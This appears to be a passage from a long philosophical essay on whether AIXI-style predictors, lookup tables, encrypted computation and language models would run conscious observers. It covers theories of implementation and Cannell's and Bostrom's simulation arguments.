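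The change would also affect which observers the hypotheses describe. Universes with several similar agents would get more weight than universes with equally many unrelated ones, because the same code can describe all the similar agents, which makes the whole description shorter. If one of these agents were conscious, some of its leading hypotheses would describe beings of its own kind, whereas any conscious beings in AIXI's hypotheses would have to be different from AIXI.

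### A separate history for every plan

Solomonoff's predictor needs only one history from a whole-universe hypothesis without chance. AIXI needs many, because it compares different plans. With two possible actions in each cycle and 20 cycles left to plan, there are

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

sequences of actions, and the same hypothesis gives a history for each of them. A computer that ran every sequence from the beginning would compute nearly 21 million cycles. If it computed shared beginnings only once, it would still need about 2.1 million. At ten cycles a second, all this covers two seconds of AIXI's future. For a plan that covers a year, the number of histories has about 95 million digits.

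AIXI will follow at most one of these sequences. Suppose a man stands next to AIXI's robot. In some histories the robot's arm hands him a cup, and in others it breaks his nose. AIXI's formula uses the reward that follows in each case. An agent that never hurt anyone could still have a world-model in which it hurts people in hundreds of thousands of ways.

Most of the universe's inhabitants are too far away for the arm to affect them within two seconds. A creature in another galaxy, for example, lives through the same two seconds in all 1,048,576 histories. AIXI would make the same choice whether a programmer computed those two seconds once and reused the result or computed them separately for each history.

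## What counts as running an observer

A programmer who computes those two seconds a million times may create more observers than one who computes them once, depending on what it takes to run an observer. Suppose that some machine evaluates the universal mixture, and that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The machine could get a hypothesis's output by computing the universe it describes step by step. It could also look the output up, prove what it must be, or compute it in encrypted form. Which of these methods would produce the universe's inhabitants is a question about implementation, the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out.

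### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. One of the simplest alternates between two states, A and B.

Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's reasoning in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock is never in the same total state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. Putnam considers the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. He labels all the rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes *a*, and its states during the other three *b*. Under these labels the rock goes through *abababa*, which matches an automaton that goes through ABABABA. The same method works for more complicated automata if more labels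 are used.

Once the agent's actions are fixed, a hypothesis that computes a finite, deterministic universe is also an automaton of this kind. If Putnam is right, every rock already contains that universe's inhabitants, so evaluating the hypothesis creates no new ones. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* adds that one person's brain would then implement infinitely many minds at once.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* replies that the labels only list the steps of the computation. The whole numbers would implement any machine equally well, with 1 standing for the first step, 2 for the second, and so on. Nobody can calculate anything with a rock because one has to know the steps before attaching the labels. But a defender of Putnam could answer that whether somebody is in pain shouldn't depend on whether the rock is useful to us.

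### What the system would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A computer that runs a program would also have done the right thing if its state had been different, and nothing in the rock corresponds to this. For example, suppose a live cell in the Game of Life survives because exactly two of its neighbours are alive. If one of those neighbours had been dead, a memory that implements the game would have changed the cell's entry to "dead".

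The requirement excludes less than one might expect. Chalmers shows that a rock containing a clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton without inputs. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and the dial is a part that stays in whatever position it starts in. States of the automaton that never come up on the actual run can correspond to other positions of the dial. Automata with inputs are harder to implement this way, but a system with a dial can still do so if it gives the right outputs and records every input. For example, a device that answers zero to every number would, with a dial and such a record added, implement a program that tests whether each number is prime and answers zero either way.

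Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another correctly for every combination of states they could be in. A fake is still possible if every region stores complete information about all the others, but a fake with three regions would triple in size at every step, reaching about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size after 100 steps. A fake of a brain would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

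This is enough to rule out rocks, but it helps less with AIXI, because the infinite computer that Cannell imagines would have room for such fakes. Chalmers thinks they shouldn't count as implementations either. He suggests that a genuine implementation might need a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but leaves the details open.

Others doubt that implementation is objective enough to decide who is conscious. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that computation is part of our description of a system rather than part of the system itself. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several automata and that we can choose which one to describe, but he insists that whether a system implements a particular automaton does not depend on our choice.

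*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the series of states that an automaton goes through on one particular run. Chalmers had conceded almost as much. Bishop and Chalmers disagree about whether it also matters what the system would have done in circumstances that never arose.

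### Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had already devised a machine to show how strange it would be if this did matter. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), he begins with Klara, a clockwork computer running a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Maudlin works out which trough Klara uses at each step of one run and lines the troughs up in that order. When the run returns to a trough, he adds a second one at that point in the line and connects the two with a pipe.

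He then builds a second machine, Olympia. At first its only moving part is an arm that travels along the row, filling or emptying each trough exactly as Klara would have done. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so on its own it doesn't run Klara's program.

To make up for this, Maudlin adds a copy of Klara for each step. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would be in at that step, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to any contents, and so runs the program. But on the planned run nothing unexpected happens, so none of the floats or copies moves.

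If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one when the copies are attached. The arm alone should not have one, because it computes nothing of interest. Yet the same physical events happen in both cases. Maudlin then imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, so that it would jam again if its block came out. The metal never touches anything, but Olympia would no longer run the program, so the toothache should stop.

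Maudlin assumes that experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. A functionalist could reply that removing the copies changes this activity, because it changes what the machine would do. Maudlin compares the case to a pinball machine, where removing pins that the ball never comes near leaves the ball following the same path for the same reasons. His brain example is harder to dismiss. Suppose recordings show every neuron in a brain firing in exactly the same way on two occasions, but someone cut a connection after the first that played no part in either. It is very hard to believe that the person was conscious only the first time.

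*Conscious Computations* responds that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Chalmers calls for an in-depth treatment of the argument but doesn't attempt one. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism, which would probably exclude Olympia, since an arm handles the expected cases while clockwork is on standby for the rest. But the puzzle would remain, because one could also hang the piece of metal in an idle part of Klara.

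Maudlin allows that brains made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious. He concludes only that running a program isn't enough, and that the active causes inside the machine must also have the right structure.

### Steps and interruptions

An ordinary computer that works through a whole-universe hypothesis in order is much more like Klara than like Olympia. When it updates a cell in the Game of Life, it reads the entries for the neighbouring cells, which determine the result. Under Chalmers's definition, such a computer runs the observers in the hypothesis. However, computers often move data around and use a pointer to keep track of it, so a part of the simulated universe may have no fixed region of memory. Chalmers suggests that the computer may then implement one automaton directly and a second one through the first. Supporters of integrated information theory would still deny that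 anyone in the program feels anything.

Dovetailing interrupts this process without changing it. On Schmidhuber's schedule, the tenth program takes nearly 43 days to get an hour of computing. Maudlin considers a machine that performs one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 in pieces. He finds it exceedingly odd that such a machine might have an experience lasting billions of years, but sees no rational objection to it. Chalmers's definition requires the memory to keep its contents during a pause. If the stored state of an observer had been different, the program would have continued differently. Chalmers also expects a computer that runs two suitable programs at once to produce two minds.

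Reusing results does make a difference. Suppose a programmer computes the two seconds of the distant creature's life once and copies its final state into the other histories. If experience requires going through the states, the creature has those two seconds of experience once instead of a million times.

### Looking the answer up

A machine could also store every output in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. If the judge had 1,000 possible sentences at each of 30 turns, the machine would need about $10^{90}$ stored replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block thinks such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster",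 even though it could hold a perfectly sensible conversation.

Block argues that the only intelligence the machine shows is its programmers'. A person with no talent for chess could likewise play well against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but disputes what Block infers from his example. It argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its use of language, not in its inner workings.

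Block's argument is about intelligence, so one could accept it and still wonder whether the table feels anything. Chalmers is troubled by the idea that an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as we are. His requirement about parts gives a reason to deny this, because the table has no regions that act on one another as an observer's neurons do.

A table for the earlier example of 20 cycles would need about 2.1 million entries, one for each sequence of up to 20 actions. If someone fills in the entries by running the hypothesis, the observers live through every history at that point, and looking up entries later creates no more observers.

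Smaller tables don't have this effect. The next state of a cell in the Game of Life depends on nine cells, so a table of 512 entries can replace the rules. A computer that uses this table for every cell still goes through every state of the universe. Tables that cover larger regions and longer times replace more of an observer's life. Chalmers's definition excludes a table only once it replaces parts that matter for consciousness, but the definition doesn't identify those parts.

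### Proving the answer

A proof can replace many steps of computation. In the Game of Life, a row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid becomes a column of three, then a row again, and so on for ever, so one can tell that it will be a row after a million steps without computing them. A predictor could likewise skip computing a civilisation on a hypothesis's work tape if it proved that the civilisation never affects the output.

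When the inhabitants do affect the camera, a proof has to account for them. The most direct proof lists every state of the universe and shows that each one follows from the one before. A machine that writes this proof by deriving each line from the previous one does the same work as simulating the universe step by step, much like Chalmers's clerk with his marks on paper. Under Chalmers's definition, it therefore produces the observers. Checking a finished proof doesn't produce them under that definition, because altering one line would make the checker report an error but wouldn't change the next line.

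A shorter proof might use a simplified description of a person, just accurate enough to predict when he will wave at the camera. In that case, the machine would run the simplified description. An account of implementation covers only which computations a system carries out, so we can't use one to determine whether that description is itself a mind.

### Computing under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version pairs each binary digit with a secret digit, and flips the original digit if the secret one is 1. Suppose the true digits are 1 and 0, and both secret digits are 1. The computer stores 0 and 1, compares them, and writes 1 because they differ. Since the secret digits are the same, this answer is also correct for the true digits without being flipped. Full schemes extend this to every operation a computer needs. A predictor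 could therefore run a whole universe in encrypted form and decrypt only the digits from the camera. To anyone without the key, the memory would look like noise.

This noise differs from Putnam's rock because Putnam has to choose his labels after seeing what the rock does. A key is a short rule that someone can fix in advance, and it decodes the memory correctly on every run. If an encrypted neighbour had been dead instead of alive, the encrypted cell would have changed accordingly. Chalmers also doesn't reject groupings of physical states just because they look unnatural. So if one key decodes every step, his definition implies that the encrypted observers are running. This would hold even if everyone lost the key, because the definition only requires that a suitable mapping exists.

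### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, proposes a mathematical test of which computations a world runs. They designed it for agents that, unlike AIXI, regard themselves as part of the universe. Such an agent finds itself by working out where the universe runs the agent's source code, rather than by using a locator.

The test relies on uncertainty about mathematics. An agent may not know what a program will output, even though logic determines it. Each of the agent's hypotheses therefore describes the physical world, the outputs of programs, and how the two are connected. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different.

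Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. By Kosoy and Appel's result for this simple case, the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. If the lamp were on exactly when the output was 1, this limit would be 0 and the program would certainly be running. If the lamp were on half the time whatever the output, the limit would be 1, and the lamp would give no evidence that the program was running.

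With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running all the time. Kosoy and Appel therefore let an agent hold a set of probability distributions without choosing between them, which is what "infra-Bayesian" refers to in the name.

The test gives no reason to think that the rock runs anybody's life, because the rock would have been the same whatever the program's output. A correctly computed lookup table reveals a hypothesis's outputs, but it may reveal nothing about the state of an inhabitant's brain, which is the output of a different program. If the stored digits are encrypted, they may be equally likely on their own whatever the inhabitants do, as with the lamp that is on half the time. But the predictor needs the key to decrypt the camera's digits, so the key is also part of the world. The stored digits and the key together reveal the inhabitants' states, so the test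 counts the inhabitants as running.

The test's result depends only on whether the world reveals a fact about a computation, not on where or how often it does so. This gives an unusual answer about the creature in the distant galaxy, since computing its two seconds a million times would be no different from computing them once.

The test also can't establish that a world doesn't run a computation, only that it does, because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further programs. It could therefore confirm that a predictor contains observers, but it could never rule them out.

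Kosoy and Appel assume that what matters about a world is the computations it runs, not its physical states. A biological naturalist would reject this assumption. They don't say which computations are conscious. Their mathematics requires an agent to prefer a world that runs more computations, at least when the outputs of programs stay the same, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. They admit this is odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. They offer several possible explanations but don't settle on one.

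The comparison below shows, for each method, whether the machine runs the inhabitants of a hypothesis. The entries under Maudlin show whether the right active causes are present, since he denies that running a program is enough for consciousness.

| Method | Chalmers | Maudlin | Kosoy and Appel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the states of a rock | No | No | Not shown |
| Stepping through the universe in order | Yes | Possibly, since stored values drive each step | Yes |
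| Interleaving it with other programs | Yes | Possibly, as for stepping in order | Yes |
| Looking up the output in a finished table | No | Probably not | Not shown, unless the output reveals their states |
| Proving the output without deriving their states | No | Probably not | Not shown, unless the output reveals their states |
| Computing under encryption | Yes, if one key decodes every step | Possibly, since stored values still drive each step | Yes, if the key exists somewhere in the world |

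## Whether a machine that could be built would contain such observers

Running a universe step by step may produce its inhabitants, but only if the machine reaches a program that computes an inhabited universe. No machine can run AIXI, so the question is about computable versions of it. Hutter defined one that runs every short program of a certain kind, and he and several colleagues built another that learnt simple games. Neither works like the dovetailing predictor that Cannell and Altair had in mind.

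### A search over policies

Hutter first considered the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to keep the mixture but include only programs of at most $l$ bits that return each answer within $t$ steps. There are about $2^l$ such programs, and the agent runs them all for every sequence of actions and replies up to its horizon. If $l$ and $t$ were large enough, some of these programs would compute inhabited universes. Hutter thought the scheme practically useless. In chess, for example, it would beat any player that searches every line of moves by brute force in time $t$, but such players are very weak, and it would take $2^l$ times as long as they do.

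He therefore defined AIXItl, which searches over policies instead of environments. A policy is here a program that reads the history and outputs an action, together with the reward it claims this action will bring. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length P and keep those that are valid proofs that some policy never claims too much.
2. Discard any of these policies that are longer than l digits.
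3. In each cycle, run the remaining policies for up to t steps each, and count a policy that hasn't answered by then as claiming zero.
4. Take the action of the policy with the highest claim.

Each cycle takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps. With $l = 20$ and $t$ at a million, that is about a trillion steps, and each increase of 1 in $l$ doubles the number.

The universal mixture is still the standard, because a policy's estimate of its own reward is too high if it exceeds the expected reward under the mixture. But the proofs only refer to the mixture, and one can prove something about a sum over all hypotheses without running any of them, so AIXItl doesn't need to list universes.

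AIXItl might simulate some universes anyway. Hutter notes that a policy could itself approximate AIXI by enumerating hypotheses and stopping after a fixed number of steps. A simpler policy could compute the Game of Life on its work tape, output the same action in every cycle, and always estimate its future reward as zero. If rewards are never negative, it is easy to prove that this estimate is never too high, so AIXItl could admit the policy. AIXItl would ignore the policy's action whenever another policy gave a higher estimate, but would keep running it, resuming each cycle from where it had stopped. A civilisation on that work tape could therefore develop for as long as AIXItl ran, without ever influencing a decision.

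All this requires enormous limits. Checking the strings in step 1 takes about $P^2 \times 2^P$ steps. If P is 1,000 binary digits, about as much information as two lines of ordinary text, that is roughly $10^{307}$ steps. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed no more than about $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history. An AIXItl that allowed proofs of even this length would therefore never reach its first action.

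### A mixture of trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a more practical program, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces AIXI's hypotheses with prediction suffix trees. These trees predict the next digit from the last few. One example tree uses the last digit and, if that is a 0, also the digit before it. After a history ending in 10, it gives a probability of 0.3 that the next digit is 1. Larger trees use digits from further back, up to a chosen depth D, and start with less weight, much as longer programs do in AIXI.

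The number of trees grows extremely fast. A tree of depth at most D is either a single leaf, which ignores the past, or a branching point with two trees of depth at most D − 1 below it. The number of trees is therefore

$$N(D) = N(D-1)^2 + 1, \qquad N(0) = 1,$$

which gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for depths 1 to 5. For Pac-Man, Veness and colleagues used a depth of at least 96. The number of trees of depth 96 or less has about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ digits.

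Even so, the program computes the exact weighted sum of all their predictions in time proportional to D. It uses a method called context tree weighting, which stores how many zeros and ones have followed each recent context. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability of another 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). For each context n, the program then combines two possibilities, that a tree stops there and that it looks one digit further back:

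$$P_n = \tfrac12 K_n + \tfrac12 P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $K_n$ is the probability of the digits seen in context n if the tree stops there, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the combined probabilities for the two longer contexts. At the maximum depth, every tree has to stop, so $P_n$ is $K_n$.

Suppose the history is 01010, D is 1, and the first digit serves only as context. The tree that makes no use of earlier digits gives the other four digits a probability of 3/128. The tree that uses the previous digit gives them 9/64, because every 0 has been followed by a 1 and every 1 by a 0. Both trees started with a weight of one half, so the second now has six times the weight of the first. Together they give a probability of 11/14, or about 79 percent, that the next digit is a 1.

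A new digit changes the counts only for the contexts that match the digits just before it. At depth 5 there are six such contexts, so six small updates revise the combined prediction of 458,330 trees.

This is an exception to premise 3, that evaluating a hypothesis means computing it. The computer takes account of far more hypotheses than it could list, because the trees share parts and it evaluates each part only once. Programs in general don't share parts in this way, so the method doesn't extend to AIXI's full mixture.

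Even if the computer did run these trees separately, none would contain a conscious observer. A suffix tree maps the last few digits to a probability, much like a small version of Block's conversation table. In the Pac-Man experiment, each cycle used 26 digits, so a depth of 96 covered fewer than four cycles.

The program also replaces AIXI's complete search of the future with random samples. Before each move in Pac-Man, it usually sampled 500 possible continuations, each four cycles long, whereas a complete search would have had up to $2 \times 10^{31}$ branches. The program's observations include four digits that indicate whether a ghost is visible to the north, south, east or west. Each sampled continuation predicts those digits but doesn't compute the movements of ghosts that are out of sight.

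Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine small problems, without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible play on eight of them, including noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent. This took half a million cycles for noughts and crosses and five million for poker. In Pac-Man, it learnt to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. In 2012, Hutter wrote that such results had muted the criticism that his approach was only a theory. Veness and colleagues were more cautious, and thought it unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound, the kind of data in which people would appear.

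### What it costs to reach a universe

Someone who wanted hypotheses as general as AIXI's could keep all programs but give priority to fast ones. Leonid Levin described a search of this kind in 1973. It gives each program p a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computer's time, so a program of ℓ digits that needs t steps finishes after a total of about $2^{\ell} \times t$ steps. In bits, the cost of a program is then

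$$\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p).$$

Using this quantity instead of length to assign weights divides each program's usual weight by its running time. Schmidhuber's speed prior is based on a similar idea.

Such a prior penalises whole universes only slightly. If a program needs $10^{120}$ steps to compute our universe, the penalty for running time is $\log_2 10^{120}$, or about 399 bits. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a universe of 11,000 bits overtook a direct model of the camera images after a million digits of data. The extra 399 bits would delay this by 39,900 digits, which a video camera would supply in a fraction of a second.

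However, Lloyd's figure is for quantum operations. With the general methods known today, the work of simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer can double with each added particle. If no better method exists, the penalty for a universe like ours could be vastly more than 399 bits. A universe with simple classical rules, such as the Game of Life, would avoid this extra penalty.

Finding a universe is much harder than giving it weight, because the prior charges only the logarithm of the running time, while a computer has to take every step. A universe with a 1,000-bit program that runs for $10^{120}$ steps would cost Levin's search

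$$2^{1{,}000} \times 10^{120} \approx 10^{421}$$

steps. If the whole observable universe had been a computer since the big bang, it would still have fallen short by a factor of about $10^{301}$.

Shorter programs would take less computation to find and run, but still far more than any existing machine can do. A computer that takes $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, takes about $3 \times 10^{25}$ steps in a year. If a simple inhabited universe has a 128-bit program, as Xu guesses, each step of that universe would require about $3 \times 10^{38}$ steps of searching, so the computer would not complete even the first step in a year. If the program is 80 bits long, the lowest figure in Xu's range, the universe would reach its 26th step in that time.

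### The busy-beaver objection

The reader of *Computation Hazards* who thought the danger imaginary had a different argument, based on the busy beaver function. This function gives the largest number of steps that any machine with a given number of states takes before halting. It eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. For machines with two symbols, the value is 47,176,870 for five states and too large to write out in full for six.

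The reader argued that the time needed to approximate Solomonoff's prior by running all machines up to a certain size grows at this rate, so brute force would never get beyond machines with five or six states on any hardware. The reader also doubted that brute force could reach $10^{1{,}000}$, even with a whole galaxy turned into a computer.

Altair answered that how long a program runs before halting has nothing to do with whether it simulates people, since programs that halt and programs that don't could both have moral status. He didn't know how much computing the solar system could provide, or how small a program could be and still matter morally, so he wasn't sure the danger could be ruled out. He also pointed out that the reader had misdescribed the function, because some functions that no computer can calculate grow quite slowly. The reader accepted this correction but stood by the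 conclusion.

Altair was right that the busy beaver function is the wrong measure. It matters when one has to wait for every program that will ever halt. A dovetailing computer doesn't have to wait, and the number of steps it takes to reach a particular inhabited universe depends on that universe's program, not on the slowest program of the same size. But the simpler arithmetic still supports the reader's conclusion. The reader's ceiling of $10^{1{,}000}$ was too high, since it would allow the search that takes $10^{421}$ steps, which Lloyd's limit rules out.

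Altair conceded that a computation that "runs most algorithms" is not realistic, and he worried that his concept of a computation hazard might not be a useful category.

The reader then argued that any practical approximation has to be selective about which programs it runs. If it selects programs that are likely to be sentient, the danger comes from the selection, and if it doesn't, the approximation is no more dangerous than brute force. The reader also expected dangerous programs to run for a very long time relative to their length, so methods designed to be fast would tend to avoid them. This is convincing for something like Levin's search, which reaches slow programs late, but less reassuring for a machine built to predict people, because that task favors programs that resemble people.

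### Efficient models of people

Altair imagines someone asking a predictor what a certain engineer will do if offered a contract. The easiest way to find out may be to simulate the engineer's mind. The question already specifies whose mind to model, so the predictor would not have to search for an inhabited universe or compute the engineer's planet. If the simulation were conscious, it would be a model-internal mind, a conscious being that exists only as part of a system's computation for predicting or planning.

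A penalty for running time could even push a predictor towards models of this sort. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers whether a speed prior would rule out hypotheses in which aliens build copies of Earth to mislead people who rely on its predictions. These hypotheses seem slow because they involve a large universe around each copy. According to the post, they would probably survive, because a hypothesis could reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be one of the copies, which might take only a short, fast program. A reader objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to work out what they would make the copies output. How much detail this requires depends on how predictable the aliens are, but if the post is right, the surviving hypotheses would contain summaries of the aliens instead of the aliens themselves.

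Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article from an online reference site about AI alignment, considers whether such a summary could be conscious. It calls Solomonoff induction an unrealistic example and focuses more on systems that model people well. An AI able to build detailed models of human minds would probably also be smart enough not to run them all by brute force. It might work with probabilities for various features of a person, without considering one specific, complete human being.

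Suppose a model describes the engineer by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether he needs money and whether he trusts the client, which gives just over a billion combinations. The model could store a probability for each feature and a few rules about how the features affect one another. No part of it would then correspond to one particular engineer. A particle filter, a common statistical method, would instead keep perhaps a thousand specific combinations, drop the ones that conflict with new evidence and copy the ones that fit. Arbital mentions particle filters as a current technique that runs many possible versions of a system. Each version is crude when it has only 30 features, but with enough features the filter would hold a thousand detailed engineers who differ slightly from one another.

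Arbital argues that avoiding exact simulation would not guarantee that a model contains no conscious being. A conscious being almost certainly doesn't have to be computed down to the level of neurons, and a model might treat some parts of a mind abstractly while computing the rest in enough detail for consciousness. The model could also be conscious without being the same person as the engineer or having experiences that he couldn't tell from his own.

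Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons applies only to systems that match a conscious brain in enough detail to determine all of its behaviour, whereas an efficient model leaves out as much as it can. A model that records only that the engineer accepts three contracts in ten is surely not conscious, and a neuron-by-neuron copy would be conscious if computational functionalism is true. The argument doesn't show where between these two extremes consciousness begins.

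The task also affects how much detail is needed. Knowing the engineer's finances may be enough to predict whether he will sign. But to predict how he would describe a headache to a sympathetic friend, a model has to keep track of where it hurts, what makes it worse and how much it distracts him. Arbital adds that even mundane problems, such as working out what the author of a toaster oven's instructions meant, can call for models of minds.

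In the comments on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI could do without such detail. Christiano imagined the first AI able to predict reasonably well which computations Yudkowsky would suspect of containing people. He found it implausible that this AI would already have to contain people itself. Yudkowsky replied that an AI which learnt the task by brute force from examples might easily simulate trillions of models of him. He thought that even a large collection of his recorded remarks would not be enough for a more limited AI to work out what he meant and how to apply it to computer programs.

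Christiano answered that a rough understanding would be enough to avoid the worst cases. For instance, an AI wouldn't need much insight to realise that Yudkowsky would object to a literal simulation of himself, and it could ask a human about anything doubtful. People often predict a friend's objections correctly from a few facts about the friend, which gives Christiano's side some support. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may do this partly by imagining how they would feel themselves, using a brain that is already conscious, and a machine would need some other method.

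### Language models and learned world-models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can continue a conversation between characters in a half-finished story, so it has to model people to some extent, but it does this without computing a universe around them. If any of its characters were conscious, they would be efficient models of the kind Arbital describes, not inhabitants of a whole-universe hypothesis.

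The characters' statements are poor evidence either way. Unlike creatures that evolved in a computed universe, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing about pain, colour and consciousness, so a character can give a moving account of a headache whether or not anything in the network works like one. Better evidence would have to come from inside the network. For example, researchers would need to find out whether it tracks a character's pain as a lasting state that affects what the character notices, remembers and avoids, or only produces the sentences that usually follow a complaint. Finding such a state would show only that the model has some of the organisation of a mind, and a critic of premise 4 could still ask why that should be enough.

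Other networks learn to predict what a camera will record or how a game will continue, and some agents use these learned world-models to plan. *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that a large enough convolutional network could simulate the Game of Life. A convolutional network applies the same small rule at every position in an image, as the Game of Life does on its grid. Christiano suggested that networks that don't reuse their settings this way are probably safer, because each extra step of computation needs its own settings. Language models are not among these networks, because they apply the same settings to every word.

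A network could run a small universe, but training might never make it do so. Training favours whatever reduces prediction errors, and simulating a civilisation in the Game of Life doesn't help predict traffic. Modelling a pedestrian does help, but a network may need little more than his position, his speed and the direction he is facing to predict whether he will step off the kerb.

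## What it implies about whether we live in a simulation

A model that tracks only a pedestrian's position and speed contains nobody who could wonder about living in it. Cannell expects future predictors to use much more detail, and in *Dreams of AIXI* he concludes that we almost certainly live inside one. His argument doesn't require anyone to build AIXI, which he treats as a limit that intelligent systems approach as they get more computing power. It has four steps:

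1. Intelligence and computing power will continue to grow exponentially.
2. As they grow, intelligent systems will become more like AIXI, and will predict by simulating possible worlds in more and more detail.
3. Sufficiently detailed simulations contain conscious observers.
4. Simulated observers like us will therefore far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated.

Some simulated civilisations would build predictors of their own, so Cannell pictures nested simulations. He expects simulators to model universes much like theirs, which would make ours a slightly simplified copy of the simulators' universe. Physicists have long failed to find a single theory of all the forces, and he takes this as a tentative hint that our laws are a makeshift approximation to laws that are simpler but take more computing. This is weak evidence, since we would expect the same failure if the theory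 were just hard to find.

Cannell also suspects that the simulators are aliens. Some stars in our galaxy are over 13 billion years old, while the Sun is about 4.6 billion, and life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a technological civilisation. If such civilisations are common, another probably arose before ours. It would have reason to simulate inhabited planets to see how they would turn out, and to test what would happen if it interfered, and our history may be one of these tests.

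### Bostrom's three possibilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a more cautious simulation argument in 2003. Like Cannell, he assumes that the right computation is conscious. He considers "ancestor simulations", in which an advanced civilisation simulates people like its own ancestors, and concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to become able to run them, almost none that could run them want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

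The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become able to run ancestor simulations, w the fraction of those that want to, and n the average number that each willing civilisation runs. If a simulated history has about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all these people is

$$\frac{p\,w\,n}{p\,w\,n+1}.$$

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand becomes able to simulate people like us, and only one in a thousand of those wants to, but each willing civilisation runs a billion simulations. Then p × w × n is 1,000, and 99.9 percent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom thinks an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to make n enormous, so the share of simulated people can be small only if p or w is extremely close to zero.

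Bostrom doesn't say which of the three claims is true. Cannell tries to rule out the second. He argues that simulators who want anything that depends on the future would have to predict it, even if they had no interest in their ancestors. If prediction always involved detailed simulation, w would be close to 1.

Bostrom's civilisations set out to create people with experiences like ours, whereas a predictor uses whatever method gives good predictions. Cannell therefore has to show that good predictions require simulating people.

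### Whether predictors need simulated people

One reader of Cannell's post objected that our universe is far too small for a brute-force search through programs. If such a search produced our world, then either our world is a virtual reality with little detail, much smaller than it looks, or the computer that ran the search is in a universe with very different physics. In the second case, we can't infer anything from the future of our universe about how common such computers are.

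Cannell replied that any advanced intelligence would use efficient approximations instead of pure AIXI, and could reuse the program for physics once it had found it. It would simulate minds in detail and use much less computation on the Earth's interior or distant regions. He believed that a laptop-sized computer at the limits of physics could simulate an Earth with billions of people and run through thousands of years in seconds, though he didn't show the calculation.

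This may answer the point about size, but it weakens the connection with AIXI. Hutter's definition doesn't specify how a practical program should find the best action, and the approximation that learnt to play Pac-Man didn't simulate the ghosts it couldn't see. A system could get closer to AIXI's performance without getting any closer to running the programs in AIXI's formula.

The reader rhollerith argued that an advanced intelligence would hardly ever run a program to learn about it. Someone with a chess program wants to know whether it plays legal moves and wins, and doesn't need a record of everything it will do. To show that one can be sure a program works without running it, rhollerith posted a few lines of code that add up a list of numbers, and offered $10 for any input that made the code fail. Another reader suggested a list that loops back on itself, so the program never reaches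 the end. rhollerith conceded the mistake, but pointed out that nobody had run the program to find it.

Cannell answered that no general method can predict a program's output faster than running it. He added that anyone with a perfect simulation of a rival's chess program could easily write a better chess program. He is right about programs in general, but a predictor rarely faces an arbitrary program or needs its complete output. His argument is stronger when the details of what people think and say affect the prediction. It only requires enough predictions of this kind for simulated people to outnumber unsimulated ones.

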